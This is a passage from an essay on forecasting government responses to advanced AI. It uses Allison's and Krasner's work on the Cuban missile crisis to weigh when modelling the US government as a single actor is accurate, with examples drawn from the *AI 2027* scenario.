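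Treating the government as one actor helps produce the other two faults. A unified government does very little until it believes in the danger, then uses all its powers at once. In a divided government, some office usually becomes worried early and uses whatever power it has, while others hold it back. This is more likely to produce a series of early, limited and partly reversed measures, which describes 2026 fairly well.

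### When one actor is a fair simplification

Treating the government as one actor works best in a short crisis that the President runs from the White House. If few people know about the problem and the President can respond through the military or an existing executive power, opponents have little time to organize. The cyberattacks on DeepCent in *AI 2027* meet these conditions. The offer to China in Plan A also meets them, but the inspections that follow do not.

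Allison chose a hard case for his argument. The missile crisis lasted 13 days, and a small group around the President made the main decisions, so the rational actor model should have done especially well. He still found that routines and rivalries affected what the President knew and which options he had. Even in a White House crisis, treating the government as one actor is therefore safer for predicting what it decides than how well it carries out the decision.

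The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that Allison had overstated his case. Krasner pointed out that Presidents choose many of the officials who do the bargaining, and that Presidents also decide whom to listen to, so on matters they care about, the government's behavior largely reflects their own values. A forecaster can therefore reasonably write "the President" instead of describing every department when the President cares a great deal about an issue and needs no new law to act.

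Treating the government as one actor is also reasonable when its factions want the same thing. Most US officials want to stay ahead of China, so forecasters lose little accuracy by saying that "the United States" does. The simplification is much less accurate for decisions about whether to pause AI development, who should inspect the labs or who should own them, because officials disagree on those questions and many of them can obstruct the others.
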